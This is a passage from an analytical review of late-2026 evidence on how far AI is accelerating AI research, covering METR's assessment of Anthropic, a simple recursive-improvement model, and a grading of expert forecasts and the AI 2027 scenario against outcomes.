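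Anthropic had itself relied partly on such answers to assess automated research. Its February 2026 Risk Report drew on an internal survey about model use, internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) said the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that the report had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could automate research completely. Six months later, METR's investigation at Anthropic found signs of such an acceleration.

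### Evidence from other companies

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and the evidence on other companies is much thinner. The essay *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, estimates that AI made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026, and that the figure had risen to about 1.6 at both OpenAI and Anthropic by the time the essay was written. These are an outsider's estimates. They cover only engineering, so the effect on overall progress would be smaller.

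The essay attributes the increase to better models and tools, and to staff learning how to use them. It also mentions that people were moving towards work that suits AI. This shift can make AI look more helpful than it is. A researcher who drops a promising idea for one that Claude can code quickly will record a large gain in speed, even if the second idea is worth less.

By October, OpenAI's agents were completing nearly half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. Ramez Naam argues that their reliability has improved much more slowly than METR's time horizons suggest. His argument is a good reason to doubt that the agents can already do research alone. It is weaker evidence against a speed-up in research, because agents that fail at half their tasks can still save time if people can spot the failures quickly.

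OpenAI's results have a more basic limit as evidence for statement D. They show that agents can do more of the work, but not whether the next model will arrive sooner as a result. Testing that would require something like METR's comparison of a company's pace before and after it began using AI heavily, with data on compute and staff over the same period.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

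AI can speed up research without making progress keep accelerating. The strong version of statement D, recursive self-improvement, requires a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research enough to produce the next improvement even sooner. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easier ideas, which works against this loop.

Suppose each improvement in AI multiplies the speed of research by s, while the next improvement of the same size takes h times as much research. If staff and compute stay the same, the time needed for improvement number n is:

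T_n = T_1 × (h / s)^(n − 1)

In the table, T_1 (the time needed for the first improvement) is set to 12 months, and each improvement is assumed to take 25% more research than the last (h = 1.25).

| Effect of each improvement on research speed (s) | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (1.0) | 12 months | 15 months | 18.8 months | 23.4 months |
| 10% faster (1.1) | 12 months | 13.6 months | 15.5 months | 17.6 months |
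| 25% faster (1.25) | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 50% faster (1.5) | 12 months | 10 months | 8.3 months | 6.9 months |

In the second row, AI makes every later improvement arrive sooner than it otherwise would, so statement D is true, but progress still slows down. Feedback from AI alone makes progress accelerate only if AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Companies also keep adding staff and chips, which can keep progress steady or accelerate it even when that feedback is too weak to do so.

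Economists study the same balance with more detailed models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced in a July 2026 note for METR, examines whether the feedback could be strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining. The answer depends on quantities that are hard to measure, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find and how far extra research effort can replace extra compute.

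METR's assessment does not settle whether one doubling of Anthropic's pace reflects a feedback loop that keeps strengthening or a single large gain from useful coding agents, after which the pace levels off. Telling these apart would require data from several generations of models. METR does mention signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, which would favour the first explanation, and says it may have given these signs too little weight.

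METR also looked for obstacles that could stop the acceleration and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this conclusion because its view of these limits changed several times as it received more detailed information. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

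People still direct the process. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If it learns to, it would be able to do the parts of the work that currently limit the overall speed-up.

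## Forecasts and how they have fared

A forecast with a date and a clear test can show whether AI progress surprised people who follow the field closely, though it does not measure what AI can do.

A record of AI beating forecasts is limited evidence about the trend. Beating this year's forecasts does not mean that AI will beat next year's, and one strong model can settle a dozen questions at once, so a dozen surprises may reflect a single advance. A count of correct forecasts also means little unless we know how hard the questions were. The State of AI Report, an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts it made between 2018 and 2025, but a forecaster can raise its hit rate by making safer predictions.

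Nobody can yet check estimates of when AI will match people at most intellectual work, a level often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). For now, comparing these estimates over time mainly shows how quickly people change their views.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Since summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. The experts include scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers.

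According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the record 80% time horizon stood at 1.5 hours when one survey opened on 20 April 2026. The panel forecast the record at the end of the year, and when a model would reach eight hours:

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
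| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That passed the public's median forecast for December and came within 20 minutes of the experts' median. METR had tested the model in March, so AI had almost reached the experts' December figure before they gave it.

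Together, the experts' two median forecasts imply a horizon that doubles about every seven months until the end of 2026 and then takes roughly three years to double again. Each median can come from a different person, so the two need not be consistent, but many experts must either have expected a sharp slowdown or not have checked what their forecasts implied.

The panel had already been too cautious about programming. In a survey in November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. However, a reader commenting on the post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five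 of them, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so they were off by about three.

The institute had found the same tendency before. In a September 2025 paper, it reported that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, including MMLU.

A longer-range forecast may also have come true early. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous unsolved problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had produced with Claude of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Inc. Russia reports that the proof had passed the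 main independent technical checks by 27 November, but that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had not recognised it.

If the proof holds up, it will be a surprise, but it won't strictly mean the forecast failed, because an expert who spread the 60% evenly over the years to 2040 would have given each year about a 4% chance.

### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

In *AI 2027* (April 2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might automate first programming and then AI research, leading to superintelligence in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. One of them suggested in an Astral Codex Ten blog post, *Introducing AI 2027*, that it be read as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. They therefore expected progress to be somewhat slower than in the scenario.

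The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, has since graded each numerical prediction by estimating how fast reality moved relative to the scenario. For instance, the scenario had the leading company's valuation reaching $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI's valuation reached that level by October, after about six months, roughly a third of the predicted speed.

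| Date of grading | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% of the scenario's pace | Averages across categories of prediction |
| August 2026 | 70 to 90% | As before, without some older predictions |
| November 2026 | Five months ahead | AI's effect on the pace of research only |

The first result, from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), depended on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project preferred averaging by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

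Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year for OpenAI against a predicted $18 billion. Programming scores were well behind. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%.

The higher grade in August does not show that progress had sped up, because the set of graded predictions had changed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which progress had fallen behind, and the late-2025 computing predictions, which it had mostly kept up with. The update kept the least accurate prediction, about public awareness of AI, which lowered the grade even though awareness has no direct effect on capability.

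The blog Second Thoughts raised a more serious objection to the 65% figure. By the project's own estimate, AI was speeding up AI research only 17% as much as the scenario called for. The shortfall mattered because AI-driven research produces the scenario's rapid final stage. Benchmarks and data-centre construction raised the overall figure.

By November the project had reversed its view of that measure. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

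Much of this swing probably comes from replacing the project's own estimates with METR's. It also depends on using METR's central figures, since the low end of METR's range implies an AI speed-up of only about 1.2 times, which would have surprised few people.

### Misses in both directions

Forecasters tended to overestimate AI benchmark scores for 2025 and underestimate revenue. Respondents to one survey predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she made the same two errors.

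For 2026 she predicted ten achievements in five areas. She gave the easier one in each area about an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and the harder one about 20%. She scored them on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026):

| Area | Easier task | Status | Harder task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
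| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Maths | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Ambiguous |

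Cotra thinks AI is reaching such milestones 30 to 50% faster than she expected, but the count supports this only weakly. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August if they came at an even pace, and three or four had occurred by then.

Progress in maths was well ahead of her forecast. She had also given an 80% chance that an agent would be able to organise a party, which involves dealing with guests, shops and a budget, but it was still doubtful whether one could. She thought all the components existed, but found no public example of an agent doing the whole job.

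Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has forecast both too much progress and too little. He had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible. When that did not happen, he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). For 2026, he expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

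Greenblatt also underestimated how much better AI would be at software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. He had expected time horizons on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he puts the ratio at around 20. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he thinks horizons are a half to a third as long as on METR's.

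Naam calculates a much larger gap, with the original AI 2027 scenario overestimating by a factor of more than 100 the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. The comparison is partly unfair because the scenario's figures referred to METR-style tasks, and Naam acknowledges that Kokotajlo and colleagues expected real work to be harder.

### Why expected dates can move later while scores rise

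On 26 July 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, listed October 2032 as its median date for the first general AI system. By 4 September the median was February 2033, according to a reader's comment under a post by the AI Futures Project. Both figures probably refer to the same question. If so, the median date slipped by about four months over six weeks. The record on Epoch AI's index did not change for most of that time.

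Over 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its expected dates later, even though the record on the index rose by about 12 points between o1 and GPT-5.2 Pro. Forecasters had already allowed for rising scores, so a smaller rise than they expected was a reason to choose a later date. Greenblatt changed his estimates that year for the same reason.

Forecast dates also move later as time passes. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an equal chance of arriving in each of the ten years from 2027 to 2036. Her median is the end of 2031. If 2027 passes without AGI and she still considers the other nine years equally likely, her median moves to mid-2032, even if nothing disappointing has happened.

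Forecasts can also depend on expectations about politics. A Metaculus forecaster who thinks governments will slow AI down should choose a later date than they would on technical grounds alone. The AI Futures Project leaves this out and forecasts what would happen if companies went as fast as technically possible.

#### How a few inputs move a distant date

Small changes in assumptions can shift these dates by years. In August the AI Futures Project used a simple model to predict when a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Let u be the factor by which AI currently speeds up programming, U the factor at that milestone and d the time in which u − 1 doubles. The wait is then:

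T = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were a current factor of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a milestone of 20. The other two rows change one estimate each, using figures he considered:

| Current speed-up | Doubling time | Wait from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 1.04 times | 5 months | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

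In 2020, Cotra estimated a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was closer to 200%, according to a retrospective quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong. Over five years, 200% annual growth compounds to a 243-fold gain, compared with 3.7-fold at 30%. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close to the actual figures.

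### How far the dates still differ

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century, and superforecasters gave 2047. The strict definition required a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

That survey preceded METR's assessment, which led several forecasters to move their dates much earlier. Eli Lifland's median for an AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers moved from about 2030 to 2027, and all his co-authors now expect it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of that at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. In November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI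 by 2028 from 50% to 65%.

These changes are not independent confirmations. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate from several measures and mostly get dates in 2027 or 2028, but much of their evidence comes from Anthropic, directly or through METR. If Anthropic's figures overstate AI's contribution, several of the extrapolations will be too early for the same reason.

### Arguments for a slowdown

In February the AI Futures Project expected growth in training compute and the number of researchers to slow. Ord's argument about RL also suggests a slowdown, because companies can expand RL from a small share of training only once.

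The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects the world's largest data centres to have a combined capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. That is growth of about 17% a year, far below the fivefold yearly growth in compute for the largest training runs. More efficient chips and giving AI a larger share of the capacity could make up the difference for some time, but not indefinitely.

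Some of the institute's panellists think high valuations and rapid data-centre construction are signs of a bubble. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, tighter budgets would slow progress. Their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

Lifland thought in August that a data shortage would slightly delay automated programming, at least if developers could not fully rely on AI-generated training data.

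### Arguments for further acceleration

Lifland and colleagues expect AI's help with research to outweigh such limits, and METR tentatively sees no limit that would stop progress within a year. In August, Brendan Halstead, another member of the AI Futures Project, expected more spending on data centres than he had in December.

Revenue may also continue to fund expansion. The AI Futures Project finds that the leading company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise on Epoch AI's index, which has recently taken about a year. The project expects revenue growth to slow, and revenue may stop tracking the index once most potential customers have signed up.

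According to *2027*, a personal blog post by The Random Archivist, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors on 28 October that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases. He said he expected further acceleration over the next 12 months. Pichai knows more than outsiders about Google's internal work, but he had an incentive to sound optimistic to investors, whose money helps fund it.
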